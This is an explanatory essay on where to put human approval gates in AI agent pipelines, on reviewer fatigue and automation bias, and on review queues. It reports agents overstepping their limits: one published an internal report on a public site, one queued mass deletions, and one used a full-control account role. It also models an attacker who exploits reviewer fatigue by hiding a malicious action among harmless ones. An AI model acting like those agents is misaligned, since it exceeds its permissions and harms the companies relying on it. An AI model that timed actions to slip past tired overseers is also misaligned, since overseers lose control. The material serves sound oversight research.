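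Inspectors make mistakes in both directions, rejecting good parts and passing bad ones. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) distinguishes inspectors whose error rates are known and constant from those who are erratic. An engineer who reviews one migration when rested and another between two meetings is probably closer to the erratic kind. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a considerable number of studies assume error-free inspection, which it calls unrealistic. Results from those studies will overstate how useful a gate is.

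The number of possible layouts doubles with each workstation, and Shetwan and colleagues found that trying them all is impractical beyond about 18 stations. In a simulation with ten stations, a shortcut that considered only layouts with exactly five inspection points came within about 3% of the lowest cost. The billing company has only 16 possible layouts at its phase boundaries, so it can compare them all in a spreadsheet.

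The harder problem is estimating *p*. A factory makes thousands of identical parts and can count the bad ones, but the billing company may migrate its customer records only twice a year. Even if one migration in ten went wrong, there would be a 12% chance of 20 good ones in a row. So 20 good migrations in a row aren't enough to establish that the error rate is below 1%, the point at which the migration gate is no longer worthwhile.

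### Only at the end, at every action, at the boundaries or at the edge

Rezaei-Malek and colleagues describe the two extremes of factory inspection. Inspecting after every stage finds defects early but may cost more than it saves. Inspecting only the finished product costs little, but the factory may have to repeat every stage to correct a fault from the first.

A single review at the end suits work that has no outside effects until then, such as a draft report or unreleased code. It doesn't suit the billing run, which has already made the charges by then. Canale and Soulis's test gives some evidence that late corrections also work less well. They took failed runs from a simulated online shop and asked AI models to repair each one by changing a single action. When they made a strong model change the last step rather than a step it chose, its score fell by 17.1 points. The test used accidental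 mistakes in a simulated shop, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people reviewing real work.

Reviewing only at the end also makes it hard to learn which phase caused a problem. Emadi shows that the evidence linking a final result to an early step fades exponentially with the number of steps in between. In one of his examples, a chip factory has 50 production stages and 10,000 test wafers. At one rate of fading, final tests can reveal problems only up to about 47 stages back, so the factory needs at least one inspection before the end. At a slightly slower rate, final tests are enough because they can reveal problems up to 72 stages back.

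Evenly spaced inspections are best if the evidence fades equally at every stage. Otherwise, inspections should be closer together where it fades fastest. This applies to learning from many runs, not to catching one bad migration. But the billing company runs only two migrations a year, so it would struggle to work out from customer complaints alone which agent needs better instructions.

At the other extreme, a person approves every action. Experiments with automated checkers suggest that checking every action improves results little, even without the delay of human review. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a coding agent that solved 75.5% of its tasks unaided. When a checker chose among five candidate actions at every step, the agent solved 76.0% and took fewer steps, but the total cost was 2.32 times as high. *Sherlock* (2025) found that a single automated check could multiply the cost of an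 output by up to 53 and the time by up to 29. Those are the worst cases, but a system that checks every step adds some cost and time with each check.

AI safety experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set research priorities concluded that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. They saw signs in evidence from companies that approving actions one by one was already becoming difficult. Microsoft had told the US government that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person, and Anthropic and Perplexity had both named approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, as a core weakness. These companies sell agents and have an interest in fewer interruptions, but AWS also warns about rubber-stamping. The experts proposed setting decision points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing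 them as an agent proves reliable.

Requiring approval only for risky actions greatly reduces the number of requests, but can still leave many. Waghmare and Sufi applied their scale to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. The agents made about seven tool calls per run, and the rule would have required 1.6 approvals. The runs were short and came from benchmarks and an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, an average run had 17 points at which the agent was about to take an irreversible action or declare the job finished. A person who had to approve every refund, cancellation and stock adjustment there would be doing much of the job.

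Placing gates between stages interrupts reviewers less often and gives them finished work to review. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes agents that improve ad-ranking models. Between stages, an engineer can approve the work, ask for changes or end the session. These reviews are meant to catch an invented code change before an expensive training run starts, and a faulty evaluation before the agent writes a proposal based on it. Tang and Tang likewise advise inspecting before the costly procedure.

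The drawback is that all work waits, even work that doesn't depend on the answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the actions that depend on the result of the one under review. While the migration waits for approval, the billing agents could still write the help page that explains the new charges. Holding fewer actions lowers *c*, so more gates are worth having.

A gate can also sit at the edge of a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's actions affect nothing outside. The agent then asks for approval only to act outside the sandbox. In the billing pipeline, this edge mostly coincides with the boundary before the migration, because the earlier phases all use a separate copy. But an edge gate would also stop a coding agent from downloading software from the internet or posting an error message on a public forum without approval, which a phase gate would miss.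 These requests are frequent enough that some companies now give them to an automated reviewer.

It isn't always obvious whether an action only reads data. A request for a web page looks like reading, but its address can carry private data out. Waghmare and Sufi found 29 recorded attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A rule that required approval for every change but let the agent read freely would have stopped 18 of those actions. Their own rule would have stopped the other 11 as well, entirely because it treats web requests as possible leaks once the agent has read data. It needed only nine more approvals across the 1,209 harmless runs.

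### What do users reject?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show a developer its plan before starting and ask permission for individual commands as it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

Developers often reject a plan just to edit it. They may turn down a good plan because they have changed their minds, prefer another approach, or forgot to mention something. The figures therefore don't prove that people review plans carefully and approve commands with little scrutiny.

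A low rejection rate doesn't show carelessness either. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who stopped only those would reject 0.1% of requests, far below the actual 3%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also thinks the 97% approval rate suggests many users click without reading. Testing whether people are careless requires planting dangerous commands and counting how many people reject them. When Anthropic did this, most testers approved them.

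Every caught error is a rejection, however, so the rejection rates limit *p* × *d* to at most 0.39 for the average plan and 0.03 for the average command. A permission request that takes ten seconds of a developer's attention can be worthwhile only if the average rejection saves at least five and a half minutes, which seems quite possible when the developer is already there. But if the request arrives at one in the morning and holds up the job until eight, the average rejection would have to save about 27 hours, at the billing company's price for delay.

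In these figures, people are also 13 times as likely to reject a plan when Claude Code asks for approval as they are to reject a command, which suggests they have more to say about plans. Even if many of those rejections are changes of mind, less work is wasted if the agent hears about them before it writes the code. That supports having a person approve the plan for work like the billing update, at least while the engineer is still in the office.

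Another weakness of frequent requests is that people turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations, but says each one should be limited to a specific command or resource and be easy to revoke. It advises against standing approvals that cover a whole type of operation.

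### Harm between the gates

An agent can do harm between gates placed at phase boundaries. Anthropic describes three cases at the company in which automated checks stopped an agent's action during ordinary work. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to shut down about two thousand groups of programs, and had queued deletions that would have cut off hundreds of the chips then training AI models. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing information, tried to use a role with full control of the account. A person who approved the plan beforehand and checked the results afterwards could have missed all three until it was too late.

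A pipeline should also limit what agents can damage between gates. If the billing agents have no access to the live database while they write code, they can't corrupt it then, whatever is in the plan. Withholding access to passwords, payment systems and the open internet limits damage in the same way.

Inside the sandbox, the harness can make steps reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of the affected file, setting or database record before an agent overwrites or deletes it. These actions don't need human approval because someone can undo them. The copies can't undo emails, published messages or requests to other companies' systems, so *Parallax* still calls for human approval of such irreversible actions. Restoring a copy could also erase edits a colleague has made since it was saved, so the restore program should check for later changes before it writes anything.

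The remaining part is monitoring. Zhou and colleagues describe how the people who run an agent can attach their own checks to particular events, such as a tool call, a change to a file or the start of a helper agent. A check can let the action through, block it or refer it to a person, so the engineer hears about the unusual command and not the other 300. How well this works depends on how much the monitor misses. Anthropic says its automated checks don't eliminate risk, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

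A company can also move the boundaries between phases. Instead of converting all 40,000 records in one phase, the billing company could convert 100 and have the engineer check them before the agents continue. A mistake would then reach 100 customers at most, and the engineer would be judging real converted records instead of a rehearsal. The extra gate causes little disruption if the engineer has just approved the start of the migration, but a great deal if the first batch finishes at one in the morning.

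## How well do people review what a gate sends them?

The billing company assumed that its engineer would catch half of bad migrations. By its figures, the migration gate takes more time than it saves if the engineer catches fewer than about 17%. People in the largest experiment on this kind of review caught fewer than that, though they reviewed single commands rather than migrations.

### One dangerous command per session

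Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for an experiment it reported in August 2026. The testers did coding work in a test environment, where they approved or rejected commands at permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

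They blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's classifier, a program that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

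Tiredness may not explain all of that fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they would probably have missed the command at any point.

The testers may also have read less closely than developers whose own work was at risk, because these weren't their projects and they lost nothing by approving a deletion in a test environment. But people who know they're being evaluated tend to take more care, so the bias could run either way.

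The experiment also covers only one type of decision, a yes or no to a single command in the middle of other work. An engineer who sets aside time to read a migration report is making a different kind of decision, and Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often than on commands. The 13.6% figure is therefore a reason to doubt the 50%, but not an estimate of the share of bad migrations the billing engineer would catch.

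A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a tester who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. It published the results when it made the classifier the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the gap is so wide that these problems seem unlikely to explain all of it.

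### Why people approve things they shouldn't

Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so approval fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can affect even the first request, so sending people fewer requests may do little about it, although doing so should reduce the fatigue that builds up over many requests.

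Researchers studied automation bias well before AI agents existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score attached. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people anchored on the number. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

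Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested something closer to a gate. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six small Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it in.

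Reviewers found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find its bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Time spent on the task was a better sign of whether people dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. That doesn't prove that slower reviews are better, because someone who finds a defect then has to spend time fixing it.

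Programming skill also seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, though both groups are very small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results hold more widely, the billing company should put knowledge of billing ahead of experience with agents when it chooses a reviewer.

The billing engineer could fall into the same trap, however rested, by taking the migration's passed tests as proof that the plan was right.

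Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. They approved 27.9% of the proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written proposals in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything.

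Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But the agents received updates during the period, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't separate the two explanations. The change was also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which looks for signs of habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments, puts it at a quarter of a standard deviation and suggests it may be too small to show up in simple measures of wording.

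### Do experienced users supervise better?

People who use agents a lot might learn when to pay attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains some evidence for this. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in about 9%.

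These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every command can redirect the agent at the next prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they switch the prompts off, they can redirect it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise as people moved from approving to watching, even if they paid the same amount of attention as before.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interventions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring, though it notes that these users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still don't intervene in about 91% of turns.

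None of this shows how good the supervision is, which would require counting the turns that needed an interruption and didn't get one. The reasons for interrupting suggest that most interruptions have little to do with preventing damage. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports this. It found that 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

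The survey also gives some reason to doubt that people who delegate more compensate by watching more closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't clearly more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

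Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions. The developers reported their own habits, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

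In the February study, only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible, for example because the agent had emailed a customer. Claude judged the calls one at a time and often couldn't tell a real action from a test. At that rate, a pipeline that takes 1,000 actions would still take eight irreversible ones. If the figure is roughly right, a person could in principle keep up with reviewing every irreversible action, but identifying those actions is difficult.

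### When extra requests make a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when software picks the actions and the reviewer gets tired. The software, which he calls a guard, gives each action a risk score. Actions that score above a threshold go to a person, and the rest run automatically. The chance that the person makes the right decision falls as reviews pile up:

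```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − capacity))
```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, reaching 50% after 50 requests and 20% after 65, where it stays.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. If the guard escalates all 125 and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the list, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, about 59% of those in the next 40, and 20% of those in the last 60. Overall, the reviewer misses 52% of the dangerous actions. Turan reports that 57% are missed, presumably because the dangerous actions come slightly later in his list.

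If the guard escalates only 64% of the actions, the reviewer sees 80 requests. Just 15 of them now arrive when reliability is at its lowest, instead of 60. Some dangerous actions run without any review, but the fresher reviewer more than makes up for them, and 42% get through. This is the lowest figure the guard can reach with that reviewer. The results for other capacities look similar:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the guard escalates everything |
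|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result depends on how well the guard chooses actions as well as on the reviewer's fatigue. If the guard picked its 80 actions at random, the reviewer would catch about 65% of the dangerous ones, but the other 45 actions would run without review. In total, 59% of dangerous actions would get through, which is worse than the 52% that get through when every action is escalated. So cutting requests makes a system safer only if the software is better than chance at picking which ones to leave out.

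An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions has already sent the reviewer 44 requests by then, and the reviewer has a 40% chance of approving the malicious one. If the guard escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer has seen 13 requests and still catches the malicious one.

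All of this depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and didn't fit to data from real people. The curve also ignores rest, so a reviewer who handles 125 requests over a month ends up as tired as one who handles them in an afternoon. His labels are few and reflect one person's judgments. When he had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, a pragmatic one marked 87 as safe and a cautious one only 45.

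As a rough comparison, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts was a little under a third of their early rate, which is within the range Turan assumes beyond 50 reviews. But his assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is much too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught 17% early on.

### Fewer requests, or better ones?

That 17% suggests that sending fewer requests would improve review only to a limited extent. A developer who behaved like the testers would still miss most dangerous commands, even if they saw only the first few prompts of every session.

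*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested ways of reducing approval requests on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model approved routine actions and sent people only ten requests, including the seven that overstepped. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer requests didn't make people more careful.

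People in another group first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests each and blocked only 40% of the oversteps. The rest got through mostly because people approved them when asked. Yan added more people to this group after random assignment ended, so the groups aren't perfectly comparable.

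We can't learn much about fatigue from the experiment, because people got through the 18 requests in under two and a half minutes. Some of the oversteps were also harmless. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a failure of supervision. But Yan's results are evidence against the idea that people with fewer requests to review will automatically review the remaining ones more carefully.

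Software can also cut requests by learning from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If the billing engineer approves 30 requests in a row at the end of a long day, the software shouldn't approve the next one on that basis.

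The evidence for giving reviewers better context is stronger. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data.

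They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
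| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The benefit of the final rearrangement is less certain. After statistical adjustment, its plausible effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. It also did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each of the two fuller formats.

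With the extra context, people took about twice as long as with the short description, found the work more demanding, and rejected 14% of safe requests instead of 8%. The extra context is still well worth including for the billing migration. If the engineer's catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, as it did between the first and last formats, each migration review would save almost two more hours on average and take an extra 17 seconds of reading. Even a tenth of that improvement would be enough to justify the extra context.

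The company could put the engineer's original request at the top of the page, followed by a plain statement of what the migration would do: "8,000 customers who have paid for a year will get a renewal date next month." That statement has to come from the records, because if the planning agent writes it, it will contain the agent's mistake.

### Planted cases, rotation and second reviewers

The experiments produced very different catch rates, even among people who saw no special context:

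| Experiment | What people judged | How many were bad | Bad ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during coding work | 1 per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code that had passed its checks | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 that failed visibly | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests with a short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | Every action of an assistant | 7 of 18 | 60% |

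People did worst where bad items were probably rarest. The tasks and participants differ too much to be sure that rarity was the cause, but it is plausible, because somebody who has just seen two bad requests will expect a third. In a real pipeline, bad requests should be rare, so reviewers there may do worse than most of these experiments suggest. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field for relying mostly on artificial tasks in controlled studies.

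A company can plant bad requests so that reviewers see them more often. There is indirect evidence that this would keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In the study of silent defects, programmers who had just seen the agent fail visibly caught 12 of the next 24 defects. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. The last figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

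Showing people their mistakes may help them review better. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing their results and 18 of 35 afterwards. Practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement, because the study had no control group that went without the results.

Planted cases would also give the billing company a measured catch rate to replace its 50% figure, but collecting enough results would take time. If an engineer catches 10 of 20 planted cases, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and a gate that opens twice a year offers few chances to plant any. The company could instead give the engineer a stack of old migration reports, some with errors added by a colleague, and see which ones the engineer sends back. The engineer would know it was a test,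 so they would probably catch more errors than in real reviews.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which researchers sent peer reviewers scientific manuscripts with planted errors. In one, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training packages improved this only modestly. In another, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none.

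Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and flagging long runs of approvals by one person for a second look. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend rotation, along with deliberate friction in the interface and work that maintains people's own skills. They worry that people who hand a task to agents for long enough lose the ability to judge it. Neither paper tests whether rotation works. If fatigue caused the whole fall among Anthropic's testers, bringing in a fresh person after 50 prompts would raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, a useful gain, but reviewers would still approve most dangerous commands. A new reviewer may also know less about the job. At the billing company, only one engineer may know enough to notice that annual customers are missing.

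Adding a second reviewer helps less than you might expect, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. If two people each catch half of the bad migrations and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, and only 5% of those it missed. With independent mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught six. Two engineers who read the same reassuring test results would probably have even more misses in common.

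The second reviewer is therefore more useful with different evidence or a different method. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an agent and a human separately auditing 340 statistical claims. They agreed on 86%, and a third check that resolved the disagreements found errors by both. At the billing company, one engineer could read the plan while someone from accounts, who hasn't seen it, works out by hand what ten customers should pay next month. If at least one of the ten has paid for the year, comparing the figures should reveal the mistake.

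## How much time and output do human checks cost?

If someone from accounts worked out ten customers' bills by hand, the check would take up a second person's time, and the migration would have to wait for whoever finished last. So far the company has estimated that its migration gate takes one hour of an engineer's time. That estimate combines several losses of time or output, which the company would have to reduce in different ways.

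### What one approval costs

Human checks most visibly take up the reviewer's time. The check at the migration gate takes only ten minutes, but a company with many agents spends that time many times a day. Baolin and Harvey found in *Balancing AI tensions* that software engineers often save time writing code, then spend it auditing and verifying what the AI wrote.

Waiting time runs from the request until somebody opens it, which was seven hours on the billing night. Its effect depends on what work is waiting for the approval. If nobody needs the new billing software before Monday, a wait from Friday night to Saturday morning does almost no harm. But if a one-hour wait makes the release miss the one afternoon when accounts can check the first invoices, it may delay the release by a week. Delays to dependent work are easy to overlook because they affect people who never see the approval request.

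Restarting after a pause takes extra work. By morning the rehearsal report is out of date, so the agents have to rehearse again and the engineer has to review the new result. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured how often approvals go out of date at Bashi AI, a London startup whose three engineers build software with agents. GitHub, which hosts their code, cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards. In less than three weeks, it cancelled at least one approval on 84 of 332 pull requests (25%). In some cases the only change was an update to match the latest version of the product. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged pull request as "close to zero effort", but the request still had to wait for him.

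Restarting takes longer when a person has to take over the work instead of just approving it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends separately measuring how long people take to acknowledge a takeover request and to gain competent control, and recording what the agent does in the meantime. The billing engineer might answer an alert in two minutes and then need twenty more to work out which customer records have changed.

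### Why a busy reviewer makes everybody wait

Suppose the billing company grows, and one engineer now reviews requests from many pipelines. A review takes *s* minutes on average, and the engineer is busy for a share *ρ* of the time. In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones.

A new request waits for every request ahead of it, and each of those takes *s* minutes on average. The average number ahead is the arrival rate, *λ*, multiplied by the average time that a request spends waiting and under review. If *W* is the average wait before review, then

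```
W = λ × (W + s) × s
  = ρ × (W + s)          because ρ = λ × s

W = ρs / (1 − ρ)
```

With six-minute reviews, the waits look like this:

| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers sharing the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | under half a minute |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | about 1 minute |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
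| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | under 2 minutes |

When requests rise from five an hour to nine, the reviewer's work less than doubles, but the wait becomes nine times as long. The wait is short at five an hour because the reviewer is idle half the time, so a manager who fills that time with more requests will lengthen it. Adding a second reviewer at nine requests an hour would greatly shorten the wait, but both reviewers would be idle more than half the time.

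The model has a weakness when there are only a few agents, because an agent waiting for approval usually doesn't send more requests. The queue therefore can't grow forever, but agents sit idle. If twelve agents each work for an hour between six-minute reviews, one engineer can review at most ten an hour, and each agent is idle for at least 12 minutes in every 72.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, uses the several-reviewer version of this model. It treats escalation as too slow when the average wait exceeds the time available to undo the action at a reasonable cost. A system can pass this test even if many requests wait too long. With one reviewer and nine requests an hour, the average wait is 54 minutes, but a third of requests wait more than an hour. A company with an hour to cancel a bad payment would therefore often miss the deadline.

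Variation in review times also lengthens the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the general formula, which multiplies the wait above by (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c*² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. In the simple model, *c*² is 1. If every review took exactly six minutes, *c*² would be 0, and the wait at nine requests an hour would fall from 54 minutes to 27.

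Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which AI saves time on the average task but makes people wait longer. A person needs about an hour to do the task by hand. With AI, they spend half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain a mistake they miss, which takes over two hours to fix later. The average time per task drops to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because an occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours, since people working by hand are then close to overloaded.

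The model also predicts that sensible reviewers will check less as the queue grows, because each extra minute on one draft delays all the others. In one calculation, when risky drafts became more common and the queue got longer, the reviewer's best policy changed from approving drafts with less than an 11% chance of containing an error to approving those with less than a 33% chance. This prediction is for an ideal reviewer and wasn't observed in real ones, but it means that a long queue could weaken a gate even if nobody is tired.

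All these waits apply only when somebody is on duty. If the billing engineer works from eight to six and requests are equally likely at any hour, a request on an ordinary weekday waits about four hours on average. Over a full week, with nobody there from Friday evening to Monday morning, the average is almost 14 hours. Faster reviews would barely reduce these averages. The engineer also starts the day with a backlog. If one request arrived every hour since six the evening before, 14 are waiting, and clearing them takes 84 minutes.

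### How often should someone check work that they can undo?

Much of an agent's work doesn't need approval beforehand. While the billing agents work in a separate copy of the code, the engineer can check on them occasionally. She wastes time reviewing good work if she checks too often, but the agents may spend hours building on a mistake if she waits too long.

Suppose each check costs *C* minutes, the agents make a serious mistake once in every *M* minutes of work, and the engineer checks every *T* minutes. The checks themselves then cost *C*/*T* for every minute of work. A mistake is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average the agents build on it for half an interval and have to redo that much. The total cost is

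```
cost per minute of work = C/T + T/(2M)

which is lowest at T = √(2CM)
```

Engineers call this the Young formula and use it to decide how often a long computation should save its state in case the computer crashes. With ten-minute checks and one mistake in 20 hours of work, the best interval is about 155 minutes. Checks and repeated work together take up about 13% of working time at that interval. The company doesn't have to hit it exactly, since checking half as often would raise the share only to 16%. Checking every hour would raise it to 19%, and checking every eight hours to 22%.

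*C* should include any time the agents spend stopped. If they pause for a check at one in the morning and nobody answers until eight, *C* is seven hours, and the best interval between checks becomes roughly 17 hours. It's therefore better to let the agents run overnight and check a saved copy in the morning than to stop them every two or three hours.

The formula so far assumes that a check catches every mistake. If it catches each one with probability *d*, a mistake survives for an average of 1/*d* checks, and the agents build on it for *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) minutes. The best interval becomes

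```
T = √( CM / (1/d − 1/2) )
```

At *d* = 0.5 that is about 89 minutes, and the total cost rises to 22% of working time. Even this estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the mistake, but an engineer who has missed an error once may well miss it again.

More frequent checks can also make each check worse. Turan showed, using an assumed fatigue curve, that sending a reviewer more work can let more errors through. Suppose the billing engineer catches half of the mistakes when she checks every 155 minutes. Switching to the formula's 89 minutes would save time only if she still caught at least 41%.

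The formula doesn't work for harm that nobody can undo. It measures a mistake by the working time lost, so a mistake made just before a check counts for almost nothing. But an email that exposes customers' addresses does the same damage whether the engineer finds out after one minute or two hours, so she has to see it before it goes out. The company can reverse some other actions, but only for a limited time. If it can cancel a charge for an hour and a check takes ten minutes, she has to start a check at least every 50 minutes, even if the formula gives a longer interval.

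### A separate schedule for each step

The Young formula suits mistakes that happen suddenly. Quality can also slip gradually, for example as customers start to ask for things that the agents handle badly. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a review schedule for this situation, with a separate interval for each step in a workflow. He calculates how long a step can run before its quality falls too low:

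```
autonomy time = (best achievable quality − required quality − complexity penalty)
                / speed of decline
```

A person should intervene at least once in every autonomy time. Quality is the share of outputs that are correct. The complexity penalty grows as the agents make more unpredictable choices, by about 0.02 in the simulations for each yes-or-no choice with two equally likely answers.

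His main example is a software workflow with a code generator, a reviewer, three parallel checks and a final decision to merge. The best achievable quality is 0.86, the required quality is 0.75 and the complexity penalty is 0.046, which leaves a margin of 0.064. If quality declines by 0.012 per period, someone should intervene after 5.3 periods. This interval is very sensitive to the required quality. If the company required 0.80, it would have to intervene after 1.2 periods. At 0.82, no intervention schedule would be enough, and the company would need better agents, better checks or a simpler workflow.

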